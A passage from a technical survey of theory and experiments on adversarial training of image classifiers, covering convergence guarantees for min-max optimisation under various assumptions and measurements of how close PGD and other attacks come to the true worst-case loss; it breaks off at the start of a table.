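If θ = ½ and σ = 1, the method needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. For θ = ¾, the bound rises to 1/ε¹⁰. At ε = 0.01, the two bounds are about 10⁴ and 10²⁰.

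The condition also excludes kinks where two peaks tie, which is where minimisers of φ tend to occur. The two-peak example has such a minimiser at x = −¼. Just to the right of it, S(x) is about 1.5 and the false peak is only slightly lower than the true one. For any a and σ, the region therefore contains the false peak once x is close enough to −¼, and the inequality fails at that peak.

Lu and Wang tested the method on random problems with 100 to 300 variables on each side, where the inner problem splits into one-dimensional searches that a global solver can handle. In every setting, the outer objective fell from between 1 and 3 to below −200. The average value gap at the end was between 0.25 and 0.84, which is small compared with that fall but well above the bound of about 0.003 that the theorem would give for its output with their constants. They chose the constants by trial, and these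 may not have satisfied the assumption. Alternatively, the runs may have continued past the point that the theorem covers.

### Small allowed sets

Another approach relies on Y being small and needs no assumption about peaks. In *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021) replace f(x,·) with its Taylor polynomial of order k around a fixed ŷ in Y and solve the resulting problem instead.

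Let D be the diameter of Y and let ρₖ bound how fast the k-th derivative of f in y changes. The polynomial differs from f by at most e = ρₖD^(k+1)/(k+1)! anywhere in Y. If y maximises the polynomial, f(x, y) is therefore within 2e of φ(x), so returning y gives a max-oracle with error 2e. For k = 1 this is essentially the smoothness-and-diameter bound. The error floor in the max-oracle theorem is proportional to the square root of the oracle's error, so for a target accuracy ε, D has to shrink like ε for k = 1 and like ε^(2/3) for k = 2.

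When k = 0, the polynomial is the constant f(x,ŷ), and a different argument applies. If ∇_x f changes by at most K per unit of distance in y, the choice of y hardly affects the outer gradient when KD is small.

The table sets K, ρₖ and the smoothness constant in x to 1 and ignores higher-order interactions between x and y. Accuracy means the norm of the Moreau envelope's gradient.

| Order | Inner search | Largest D for accuracy ε | Total work |
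|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: train at ŷ | ε/24 | 1/ε² |
| 1 | Maximise a linear function | 0.42ε | 1/ε² |
| 2 | Maximise a quadratic | 0.80ε^(2/3) | 1/ε^(13/3) |

These are the diameters at which the replacement is safe. The theorem for the order-1 algorithm has a stricter constant, D ≤ ε/200.

If ŷ is the unmodified image, the order-0 algorithm is ordinary training, so adversarial training is unnecessary against a weak enough attacker. When K is small, the order-1 algorithm moves to the corner where the linear approximation is largest and takes the outer gradient there. If the constraint set is a box, this is training with the fast gradient sign method, so the theorem justifies that method on very small boxes.

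At order 2 the algorithm requires Y to be a Euclidean ball, because maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard. From order 3 on, maximising the polynomial is intractable even over a ball.

Ostrovskii and colleagues also show that the thresholds are nearly the best possible. For order 0, take f = −½x² + xy with x and y between −½ and ½, so that D = 1. Fixing ŷ = ¼ gives the surrogate −½x² + ¼x, which is exactly stationary at x = ¼. But the worst-case loss is φ(x) = −½x² + ½|x|, and the gradient of its envelope at x = ¼ is ½. Scaling the example gives KD/2, so no theorem of this kind can guarantee an accuracy better than KD/2. Their positive result guarantees 24KD, which is within a constant factor of this limit. Similar examples for higher orders match the upper bounds up to constants and a factor that grows with k.

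They name adversarial training as a natural application, since an attack has to be small to go unnoticed. But the guarantees depend on the Euclidean diameter D, which is about 3.48 for the usual CIFAR-10 box. With unit constants, the best accuracy that any of the three orders can guarantee on this box is between 6 and 9. If f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in x, the envelope gradient never exceeds 1 anyway, so the guarantee adds no information.

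### A penalty instead of a hard limit

The attacker's problem can also become easier if we change it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the limit on y and charge for distance instead. For each image, the attacker maximises

f(x,y) − γ‖y‖².

Suppose f is ℓ-smooth in y. When y moves by v, f rises above its tangent plane by at most (ℓ/2)‖v‖², while the penalty rises above its own by exactly γ‖v‖². The difference therefore lies below its tangent plane by at least (γ − ℓ/2)‖v‖². If γ > ℓ/2, the penalised loss is strongly concave with constant 2γ − ℓ, however many peaks f has. (The paper states the threshold as γ ≥ ℓ for costs with half the curvature of ‖y‖².)

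If the gradient of the penalised inner objective has norm g, the objective is now within g²/(2(2γ − ℓ)) of its maximum. With ℓ = γ = 1 and g = 0.1, that gap is at most 0.005. Gradient ascent converges at a linear rate on the inner problem, and the outer loop converges as fast as ordinary training with noisy gradients until it reaches a floor set by the inner error.

The penalised maximum also gives an upper bound on the loss under a hard limit. Call it P. Any y with ‖y‖ ≤ r satisfies

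f(x,y) = [f(x,y) − γ‖y‖²] + γ‖y‖² ≤ P + γr².

Averaged over the data, the same bound covers an attacker who can divide a total budget of squared distance unevenly between images. The bound applies as is to a fixed test set. Extending it to unseen data adds a statistical error term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use.

The bound is exact when r equals the distance the penalised attacker moves. As an example with larger r, suppose the loss on one image is 1 + sin y, which has ℓ = 1, and γ is the best value that is at least ½.

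| Radius r | True worst loss | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 5.90 |

A smaller γ would be preferable for a larger radius, but concavity may be lost when γ is below ℓ/2. P + γr² would still be a valid bound if P were the true maximum. However, an ascent might stop at a lower peak, and the computed bound could then be too small.

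The penalty also limits how far the attacker moves during training. At the penalised maximum the gradient of f equals 2γy, so with γ > ℓ/2 the attacker reaches distance d only if the slope of f there exceeds ℓd. The corners of the CIFAR-10 box are 1.74 from the centre. At ℓ = 1, a certificate that covers them adds at least 1.5 to P. For comparison, a ten-class network that guesses uniformly has a loss of 2.3.

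Sinha and colleagues say that for large budgets the method becomes a heuristic like the others. On MNIST it matched or beat the alternatives against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. The guarantee needs a finite ℓ, and hence smooth activations.

### Structured classes for extragradient

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, make an assumption about x and y together. Write u for the pair (x,y) and F(u) for the pair of gradients (∇_x f, −∇_y f), so that gradient descent ascent moves along −F(u). The weak Minty condition is that some stationary pair u* satisfies

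⟨F(u), u − u*⟩ ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(u)‖² for every u,

with ρ below 1/(4L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. If ρ = 0, the step never points away from u*. A positive ρ lets it point away a little, but only where the gradients are large.

Their method, EG+, is extragradient with a trial step twice as long as the real one. Under the condition each round brings u closer to u*, which supplies the steady measure of progress that min-max problems normally lack. After k + 1 rounds, the smallest ‖F‖² at a trial point is at most

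2L‖u₀ − u*‖² / ((k + 1)(1/(4L) − ρ)).

With L = 1, ρ = 0 and a starting distance of 1, about 80,000 rounds are enough to reach a gradient of 0.01. Diakonikolas and colleagues treat only unconstrained x and y. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) describes a later extension, CEG+, that achieves the same rate with constraints. When gradients are noisy, the usual remedy of shrinking all the step sizes no longer works. In *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size* (2023), Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping one of the two step sizes fixed.

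Unlike the other conditions, this one doesn't guarantee that a small gradient means a small value gap. The function f = −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y² satisfies it with ρ ≈ 0.2, and EG+ converges to the origin. But f(0,y) = 0.05y², so y = 0 is the attacker's *least* harmful choice at x = 0. With ρ = 0, u* must be a Nash equilibrium and x* a minimiser of φ, but the method may still stop elsewhere, for instance in a flat region where f is below its maximum over y.

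The condition excludes every function with two nondegenerate stationary pairs, including the two-peak example, which has them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To see why, suppose there is a second stationary pair v, and compare the inequality at u = v + w and u = v − w for a small w. F has nearly opposite values at the two points, so the left-hand side changes sign unless its first-order part is zero. The right-hand side is only second order in w. The inequality can therefore hold at both points for every such w only if the matrix of second derivatives at v is singular, which means that v is degenerate.

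The inequality only has to hold within twice the starting distance from u*, which helps a run that starts close to a solution. But in a network, swapping two hidden units turns any stationary pair into another one. If both pairs lie within that distance, the inequality requires that the gradient at the copy not change to first order along the straight line towards the original, and there is no obvious reason to expect this.

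### Which of these can a developer check?

A developer can refute the PL and KL inequalities but not confirm them, because they contain φ(x), the unknown maximum loss that the search is trying to find. If an attack stops with gradient norm g and another attack on the same image finds a loss higher by Δ, then μ is at most g²/(2Δ). Failing to find such a pair of points doesn't confirm the inequalities. Lu and Wang suggest trying different constants until the algorithm's performance stabilises, which is a sensible way to tune it but doesn't verify the assumption. The weak Minty condition can't be confirmed either, because it involves an unknown u* and every pair around it, though a second nondegenerate stationary pair within range would refute it.

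Arguments based on small sets or penalties depend on bounds on derivatives. For a network with smooth activations, one can derive these bounds from the weights, but they tend to be loose. The Taylor method needs bounds that hold for all weights that might arise during training, while the penalty certificate needs a bound only for the finished network.

Sinha and colleagues used a check that takes less computation, calculating second derivatives at the training images. On MNIST, they found the penalised loss strongly concave for 98% of the training data. This leaves 2% of the images without a guarantee, and the curvature at an image doesn't determine the curvature at every point the attacker might reach.

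With a proven ℓ, however, the whole certificate is computable from one imperfect attack. If the ascent returns ŷ with penalised gradient norm g, the loss within radius r is at most

f(x,ŷ) − γ‖ŷ‖² + g²/(2(2γ − ℓ)) + γr².

For 1 + sin y with γ = 1, an ascent that stops early at ŷ = 0.4 gives 1.237 + r², while the exact penalised maximum gives 1.232 + r².

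## What can be guaranteed against an adversary of limited power?

The assumptions in the previous section restrict the loss, but a developer can restrict the attacker instead. If no feasible search finds the global maximum, the developer can replace φ with the highest loss that a stated attacker reaches, and prove convergence for that objective. Such theorems allow nonconcave losses because the attacker need not find a global maximum, but the guarantee covers only the stated attacker.

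### Training against a list of attacks

Fiez and colleagues give the attacker k algorithms, A₁, …, A_k. Each one takes the weights x and returns a perturbation, and the attacker keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. The developer then minimises

g(x) = max over i of f(x, Aᵢ(x)).

The list may contain the same algorithm several times, with different starting points. If the algorithms make random choices, g is the average of this maximum over those choices. No attack can produce a loss above the true worst case, so g(x) ≤ φ(x).

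The proof requires every Aᵢ to be smooth, so that the returned perturbation and its derivative both change at a bounded rate as x changes. Each f(x, Aᵢ(x)) is then smooth in x, so g, the maximum of finitely many smooth functions, is weakly convex. The convergence theorem for max-oracles therefore applies with g in place of φ. The oracle is now exact, since finding the largest of k numbers takes k − 1 comparisons.

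The gradient has an extra term. If A is the algorithm that wins at x,

∇g(x) = ∇_x f(x, A(x)) + DA(x) · ∇_y f(x, A(x)),

where DA(x) holds the derivatives of the returned perturbation with respect to the weights. Ordinary adversarial training treats the perturbation as a constant and uses only the first term. The second term is zero if the attack has reached a point where the gradient in y is zero, but it matters when the attack stops early. Software can compute it by differentiating through the ascent steps, which roughly doubles the cost of an update.

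A small example shows what the second term does. Let f(x,y) = xy − y²/2, which has a single peak at y = x, so φ(x) = x²/2 and the best x is 0. Suppose the attack starts at y = 1 and takes T steps of size 0.1. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the peak, so with r = 0.9^T,

g(x) = x²/2 − r²(x − 1)²/2.

| Ascent steps T | Where x settles, first term only | Where x settles, both terms |
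|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.00 | −4.26 |
| 10 | −0.54 | −0.14 |
| 40 | −0.015 | −0.0002 |

The full gradient gets closer to 0, but it leads to the minimum of g, which differs from the minimum of φ. Fiez and colleagues saw the same pattern in a generative model with one parameter. When the adversary took 100 steps from a start drawn between −0.5 and 1, neither gradient led to the correct parameter, though the full one came much closer, and when it took 1,000 steps, both gradients led to the correct parameter.

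### The cost of a longer attack

Suppose |f| is at most B, and let Ĝ and L̂ be the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of the loss that the attack reaches. Fiez and colleagues prove that 16BL̂Ĝ²/ε⁴ outer steps are enough to reduce the typical gradient of g's Moreau envelope to ε. If the attacks are deterministic, a more elaborate method needs only about 1/ε³ gradients, or 1/ε² times a polynomial in k.

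The constants depend on the length of the attack. Let G and L be the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of f, and let its second derivatives change by at most ρ per unit of distance. Then

Ĝ = G(1 + G′) and L̂ = L(1 + G′)² + GL′,

where G′ and L′ bound how fast the returned perturbation and its derivative change with x. For T ascent steps of size α, G′ is the bound given earlier, (1 + αL)^T, or αLT if f is concave in y. The corresponding values of L′ are 4(ρ/L)(1 + αL)^(2T) and (ρ/L)(1 + αLT)³. The table gives the bound on outer steps, multiplied by ε⁴, with α = 0.1 and every other constant equal to 1.

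| Ascent steps T | Any smooth f | f concave in y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,200 | 770 |
| 40 | 350 million | 60,000 |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 million |

A longer attack usually brings g closer to φ, but without concavity the constants in the theorem soon grow too large for it to be useful. Fiez and colleagues think this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although they did not see it on MNIST.

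### Projection and the MNIST experiment

The theorem doesn't cover PGD, because projection is not smooth enough. Fiez and colleagues show this with f = xy, where x is between 0 and 10, y is between 0 and 1, and the attack takes one projected step from y = 0. With a step size of 0.5, the attack returns x/2 until it reaches the limit at y = 1. The resulting loss is x²/2 up to x = 2 and x after that, so its slope drops from 2 to 1 at x = 2. The slope of a weakly convex function cannot drop suddenly like this. The sign function in PGD is even less smooth, because a step of size α can jump by 2α when a slope changes sign. Fiez and colleagues list projected gradient ascent as future work.

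For their adversarial training experiment, they therefore dropped the projection and the sign function. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 passes over the data, in batches of 50, against attacks of 10 ascent steps of size 4. Over five runs, training with only the first term of the gradient made the network much more accurate under attack than ordinary training did, and training with both terms did better still. The ranking was the same against attacks with 20 and 40 steps.

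Without projection, however, the attacker has no fixed radius. Ten steps of size 4 can move an image by at most 40 times the largest gradient norm during the attack, so a network can weaken the attack by making its gradients small, as a very confident network does. The second term of the gradient favours weights that make the attacker's gradients small. Fiez and colleagues also tested attacks with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that small ones don't slow it down. But the number of steps times the step size was only 0.04 in those tests, so each pixel could move by roughly 0.04, compared with a radius of 0.1 in the MNIST tutorial described earlier.

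In the two-peak example, minimising g also takes the weights to the edge of the region where the attack fails. When the attack starts at y = −0.1, the loss it reaches jumps from 0.51 to the true worst case of 2.65 as x rises past 0.283, so g is lowest just below that point.

Adding an attack to the list can help a lot. With a single attack from y = −0.5, g is lowest at x = 1, where g = 0 and φ = 5. If a second attack starts from y = 0.5, the two find both peaks for every x between −2.9 and 2.4. In that range g equals φ, and its minimum is at the correct solution, x = −1/4. But the theorem holds for both lists, so it can't be used to identify which starts are missing.

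### Wide networks and the loss under the training attack

For very wide networks there is a stronger kind of result, which bounds the value of the loss instead of a gradient. It comes from online learning, the study of methods that face a new loss function at every step. Suppose f is convex in x and L-Lipschitz, and let ŷₜ be whatever the attack returns at step t. Pick any fixed weights u. By convexity,

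f(xₜ,ŷₜ) − f(u,ŷₜ) ≤ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩,

where gₜ is the gradient in x at (xₜ,ŷₜ). A gradient step of size η changes the squared distance to u by −2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖². Adding this up over T steps, and using f(u,ŷₜ) ≤ φ(u), gives

average of f(xₜ,ŷₜ) ≤ φ(u) + ‖x₀ − u‖²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

With a suitable η, the last two terms sum to L‖x₀ − u‖/√T, so the average loss under the training attack is soon almost as low as the best worst-case loss any weights can achieve.

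This argument does not depend on the quality of the attack. A useless attack makes the bound easier to satisfy because it lowers the left-hand side. The two-peak function is convex in x, and the run that ended at x = 1 satisfies the bound even though its worst-case loss more than tripled.

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) extended this argument to neural networks. When a network is wide enough, training barely moves each weight, so the output is almost linear in the weights and the loss is almost convex in them. They prove that the loss under the training attack comes within ε of the lowest worst-case loss available near the initial weights. To show that this lowest loss is close to zero, they need a nonstandard activation function and a width that grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, d. For a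 CIFAR-10 image, 2^d has 925 digits. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) reduced the required width to a polynomial and allowed ordinary ReLUs, provided that the training inputs are far enough apart.

If the attack is an exact max-oracle, these theorems bound φ. With PGD, they bound only the loss that PGD reaches on the training set, and a stronger attack on the same images may find a much higher loss.

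### Greedy adversaries

Mangoubi and Vishnoi define the attacker by the paths it can follow instead of by a list of algorithms. An ε-greedy path starts at the current y and moves continuously at unit speed. The loss never falls along it at a rate above ε, and apart from a finite number of corners, at least one of the following holds at every point:

- the slope of f along the path is above ε;
- the curvature of f along the path is above √(Lε), where L now bounds how fast the second derivatives of f change.

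A greedy path can climb slopes, leave saddle points and go any distance, but it cannot cross a valley. The attacker in the definition of a local minimax point, by contrast, must stay nearby. The greedy max g_ε(x,y) is the highest loss at the end of any greedy path from y. In the two-peak example at x = 1, a greedy path from y = −0.1 climbs to y = 1, where the loss is 5. At y = −1 the loss is 0 and every direction leads downhill, so the greedy max from there is 0.

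A pair (x*,y*) is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if y* is approximately a local maximum of f(x*,·) and x* is approximately a local minimum of g_ε(·,y*). For y*, this means a gradient of at most ε and a curvature of at most √(Lε) in every direction. The condition on x* takes more care, because g_ε can jump. Mangoubi and Vishnoi cap it at its current value and then average it over Gaussian noise ζ with a small width σ:

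S(x) = E[ min( g_ε(x + σζ, y*), g_ε(x*, y*) ) ].

At x*, S must have a gradient norm of at most ε and a curvature of at least −√ε in every direction. The cap is included because averaging without it can shift a local minimum at a jump discontinuity.

An equilibrium of this kind exists for every bounded f with Lipschitz second derivatives when x and y are unrestricted. If |f| ≤ b and σ ≤ 1/√(εd), the algorithm finds one from any starting point with probability at least 9/10. The number of evaluations of f and its first and second derivatives in y is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/σ, b and L. This is consistent with the hardness results for finding stationary pairs, which concern constrained players. The theorem assumes unconstrained players, so it doesn't cover an attacker confined to a box.

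Computing g_ε exactly could mean comparing infinitely many paths, so the algorithm follows just one. Call the loss at the end of that path h(x,y). It is a lower bound on g_ε. If y* is already approximately a local maximum at x*, no greedy path leaves it, and h and g_ε agree at (x*,y*). Hence, if x* is a local minimum of h, then for every w near x*,

g_ε(x*,y*) = h(x*,y*) ≤ h(w,y*) ≤ g_ε(w,y*),

so x* is also a local minimum of g_ε.

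The loss at an equilibrium can be misleading even when x* is right. In one of Mangoubi and Vishnoi's examples, f has ridges of height 1.2 and 2 and a dip of depth 1 at x = 0. The points (0, 2) and (0, −2) are both equilibria with the best possible x, but the loss is 1 at the first and 0.2 at the second.

The weights can be wrong as well. Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that, for a bounded f, every local Nash equilibrium is also a greedy adversarial equilibrium once σ is small enough. So if we make the two-peak function bounded by flattening it far from its peaks, the pair (1, −1) qualifies, with a worst-case loss of 5. Under the definition, the attacker starts at y*, where the developer's search ended, but a real attacker can start anywhere in Y.

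### A version that uses only gradients

Second derivatives are expensive for a large network. Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2020), in *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent Min-Max Optimization Algorithm*, drop the curvature condition, so a path only has to rise at a rate of at least ε. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random change to x from a proposal distribution Q, such as the distribution of noisy gradient steps.
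2. Run gradient ascent from the last y until the gradient is small.
3. Keep the new x and y if the loss is now lower by a set margin. Early in training, sometimes keep them even if it is not.
4. Stop after a long run of rejections.

At the pair the algorithm returns, a random proposal has probability at most ω of lowering the greedy max by more than δ. Finding this pair takes b³L³/(δ³ω³ε⁴) evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, where L is the smoothness constant. With b = L = 1 and δ = ω = ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁰ evaluations.

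Unlike Mangoubi and Vishnoi's bound, which is polynomial in the dimension d, this bound doesn't contain d explicitly. But it can still depend on d through ω. Suppose a network has a million weights, only one of them can still lower the loss, and Q changes one weight at random. A proposal then helps with probability at most 10⁻⁶, so the current weights pass the test for any ω above 10⁻⁶. Setting ω below 10⁻⁶ makes the bound at least 10¹⁸ times larger than it is at ω = 1. A better Q would avoid this, but the theorem doesn't supply one.

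The attacker is also weaker than Mangoubi and Vishnoi's. For f = y² − 2xy at x = 0, a search that starts at y = 0 stays there because the slope of f in y is zero, although y = 0 is the least harmful choice. Mangoubi and Vishnoi's attacker would leave, because f curves upwards in y.

Keswani and colleagues tested the method on generative models, not on adversarially trained classifiers. On data with four clusters, their models learned all four in 70% of 20 runs, compared with 20% for gradient descent ascent with the same number of ascent steps.

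### Choosing a distribution over perturbations

Another way to change the inner problem is to let the attacker choose a probability distribution λ over perturbations and score it by its average loss:

max over λ of E[f(x,y)], with y drawn from λ.

For a continuous loss on a box, the optimal value is still φ(x), because an average cannot exceed the maximum, and a distribution concentrated near a maximiser has an average loss as close to the maximum as we like. But the objective is now linear in λ, because its value at an equal mixture of two distributions is the average of its values at each. When a linear objective is maximised over a convex set, every local maximum is global.

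Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reach this form through duality. They write φ(x) as the smallest number t for which f(x,y) ≤ t at every y in Y. This is a problem with infinitely many constraints, and λ gives the weight on each constraint. They allow only distributions with a density, which cannot put all their weight on one point, and they give the best one as

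λ(y) = max(f(x,y) − μ, 0)/γ.

Here μ is a cutoff, and γ makes the total probability 1.

This formula is slightly too strong as stated. For the loss 1 − y² with y between −1 and 1, a cutoff of 1 − h gives an average loss of 1 − h/5, which is below the maximum of 1 for every positive h. A density of this form can be optimal only if something else limits how concentrated λ may be, because otherwise raising the cutoff always increases the average loss.

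The hardness results for the inner maximisation also apply to sampling from λ, because every sample has a loss above μ and an exact sampler is therefore a max-oracle with ε = φ(x) − μ. For convex quadratic forms over a cube, sampling is NP-hard once μ is above about 64% of the maximum. For the function with one bump at a hidden corner, all of λ lies on the bump if μ is zero or more, so the sampler has to find the bump.

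A low cutoff makes sampling easier but can miss the worst case almost entirely. For example, if the loss is 1 on a millionth of the box and 0.1 everywhere else, the average loss under λ with μ = 0 is about 0.10001.

Robey and colleagues sample with a form of Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to gradient ascent and includes PGD as a special case. The noise helps the search explore but may not move it from one peak to another. In the two-peak example at x = 1, with μ = −1, λ is positive on an interval around each peak and zero in between. A walk that follows λ in small steps stays in the interval where it started.

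The method can still be a good way to train. On CIFAR-10 it produced a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with more than 50% accuracy under attack and more than 85% on clean images. Robey and colleagues conclude that a developer can solve the robust problem without finding worst-case perturbations. This is correct because nearly worst-case perturbations are enough, but they can be just as hard to find.

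### Do real attackers have limited computation too?

Fiez and colleagues defend their objective by arguing that maximising a nonconcave function is NP-hard, so an attacker with limited computation cannot do it in general either. Mangoubi and Vishnoi make a similar case, noting that limiting the adversary's computation has also led to useful results in coding theory and cryptography. If no feasible attack can find the global maximum, a developer may not need to defend against it.

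These theorems are weaker than the comparison with cryptography suggests. A cryptographic proof typically covers every efficient algorithm, assuming a particular problem is hard, while these theorems cover only k named algorithms, or rising paths from one starting point. In the two-peak example, the ascent that finds the loss of 5 starts from a different point but needs about as much computation as the one that misses it, so a limit on computation gives no protection.

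The attacker can also concentrate its effort on one image. Training in the MNIST experiment used 60 million ascent steps (100 passes over 60,000 images, with 10 steps per image). An attacker with the same budget could run 6 million 10-step searches on a single image, from different starts. Fiez and colleagues say that the number of ascent steps in training should reflect the power of the attacker one wants to withstand. Matching this attacker would take 60 million steps per image on every pass, 6 million times the computation they used for the inner search.

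## How close to the true worst case do attacks on neural networks come?

No theorem so far gives the value gap at the perturbations an attack finds for an actual network, so researchers have to measure it. On a small network, they can use an exact solver to find the true worst case for comparison. On a larger one, they can only run a stronger attack and count how many more images the network misclassifies.

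### Restarting the search

The best-known evidence comes from restart experiments that Mądry and colleagues ran in 2017. They started PGD from 20 random points in the box around each image, using images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values. With 100,000 starts per image, each run until the loss stopped rising, the final losses still clustered tightly, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

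The searches had found more than one peak. Two end points were roughly as far apart as two random points in the box (about 1.4 for the usual CIFAR-10 box), and the two perturbations were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between the end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does.

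Similar losses across random restarts are good evidence that a few more restarts will not help much, but weaker evidence that the attack has found the maximum. If 100,000 random starts all miss the higher peaks, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of starting points lead to them. But in 3,072 dimensions, a box that spans 99.5% of the allowed range in every coordinate holds only 0.00002% of the volume. If only starts in this box led to a higher peak, 100,000 random starts would all miss it 98% of the time.

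Restarts can also affect accuracy more than the clustered losses suggest, because a small rise in loss may change a prediction. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from a single start. With 20 starts this fell to 90.4%, and with 20 starts of 100 steps each to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

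### Comparing PGD with an exact solver

Given enough time, an exact solver either finds a misclassified point in the attacker's box or proves that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one that uses a binary variable to represent whether each undecided ReLU is on or off. It settled every test image for five MNIST networks, so we know exactly how many vulnerable images PGD missed. Errors are in per cent.

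| Network and training | Radius | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21% |
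| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and covers only images that the network gets right without an attack but wrong somewhere in the box. The true robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network was 90.3%, and PGD estimated it at 91.0%. That gap of 0.7 percentage points means PGD failed on about one in eight of the images it could have broken.

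The other four networks come from certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the loss, so their results are less relevant to adversarial training. Among them, the share that PGD missed grows with the radius.

On CIFAR-10 the solver ran out of time on some images, so the true worst-case error is known only to within a range. For a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs at radius 8/255, it is between 77.3% and 77.6%, compared with 76.5% under PGD. But this network misclassifies 72.9% of images even without an attack, so PGD could miss adversarial examples only on the remaining 27.1%.

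On the certified networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that a single PGD search usually succeeds if some misclassified point is close to the original image. The success rate drops sharply when the nearest such point is close to the edge of the box, presumably because fewer starts lead there. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of PGD failing at radius 0.1. After 200 PGD steps and 10 restarts on an MNIST digit, the network still classified the worst perturbation found as an eight, but an exact solver found a perturbation that the network classified as a two.

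Other comparisons measure the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified point, which an attack overestimates if it finds only a more distant one. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. In the cases where an exact solver finished, the true nearest point under the ℓ∞ norm was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found, with or without adversarial training. For one digit it was 21% to 47% closer.

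In the worst cases, the search first followed the gradient away from the nearest point and ended in a worse local optimum. A small first step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps did not help much. Restarts may therefore do little to fix some of these failures, even in a network this small.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran seven attacks on each of about 4,500 images and kept the closest misclassified point they found. Their networks had 2,000 to 80,000 weights. The distances to these points exceeded the true minimum distances by an average of 4.1% for MNIST and 2.2% for CIFAR-10. If every distance were 2.2% too large, a test at radius 8/255 would wrongly pass only those images whose true distance is between 7.83/255 and 8/255.

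That is encouraging, but an attack can do well on average and still occasionally miss the worst case by a lot. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver did not prove its answer optimal, and these may be the harder ones. All of these comparisons used networks much smaller than those at the top of RobustBench.

### Misclassifications that survive every attack

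Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that, given their pattern, training a network to have many misclassified points near the edge of the box might make it look robust when it isn't. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *SoundnessBench* to test verification software. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs with 10 to 75 coordinates. One part of the training loss pushed the network to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of the box. The other part was adversarial training, which removed misclassifications that PGD could find. It used perturbations from the last 300 passes over the data, because training against only the newest perturbation tended to bring back older misclassifications.

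Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted points. An evaluator relying on them would have wrongly concluded that the network was robust on the corresponding inputs.

The planted points tend to be very close to the decision boundary. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the nearest correctly classified point was less than 0.001 away on average, while the boxes had radii of 0.5 and 0.2. An annual competition for verifiers now uses the method in a benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance of this benchmark has a misclassified point, so a verifier that certifies an instance probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists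 a version with an additional residual network.

A network can therefore have misclassifications that attacks miss, even when inputs have only ten coordinates and the search is far more extensive than in most evaluations. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks to have these misclassifications, so it is unknown how often ordinary adversarial training produces them.

### Running a stronger attack on the same network

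For large networks, the usual check is to replace PGD with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adapt their step size (APGD), a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues attacked several versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of them. The PGD-trained network is the best checkpoint from its run, and the other network is the last checkpoint from its own.

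| Training attack | No attack | One step | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
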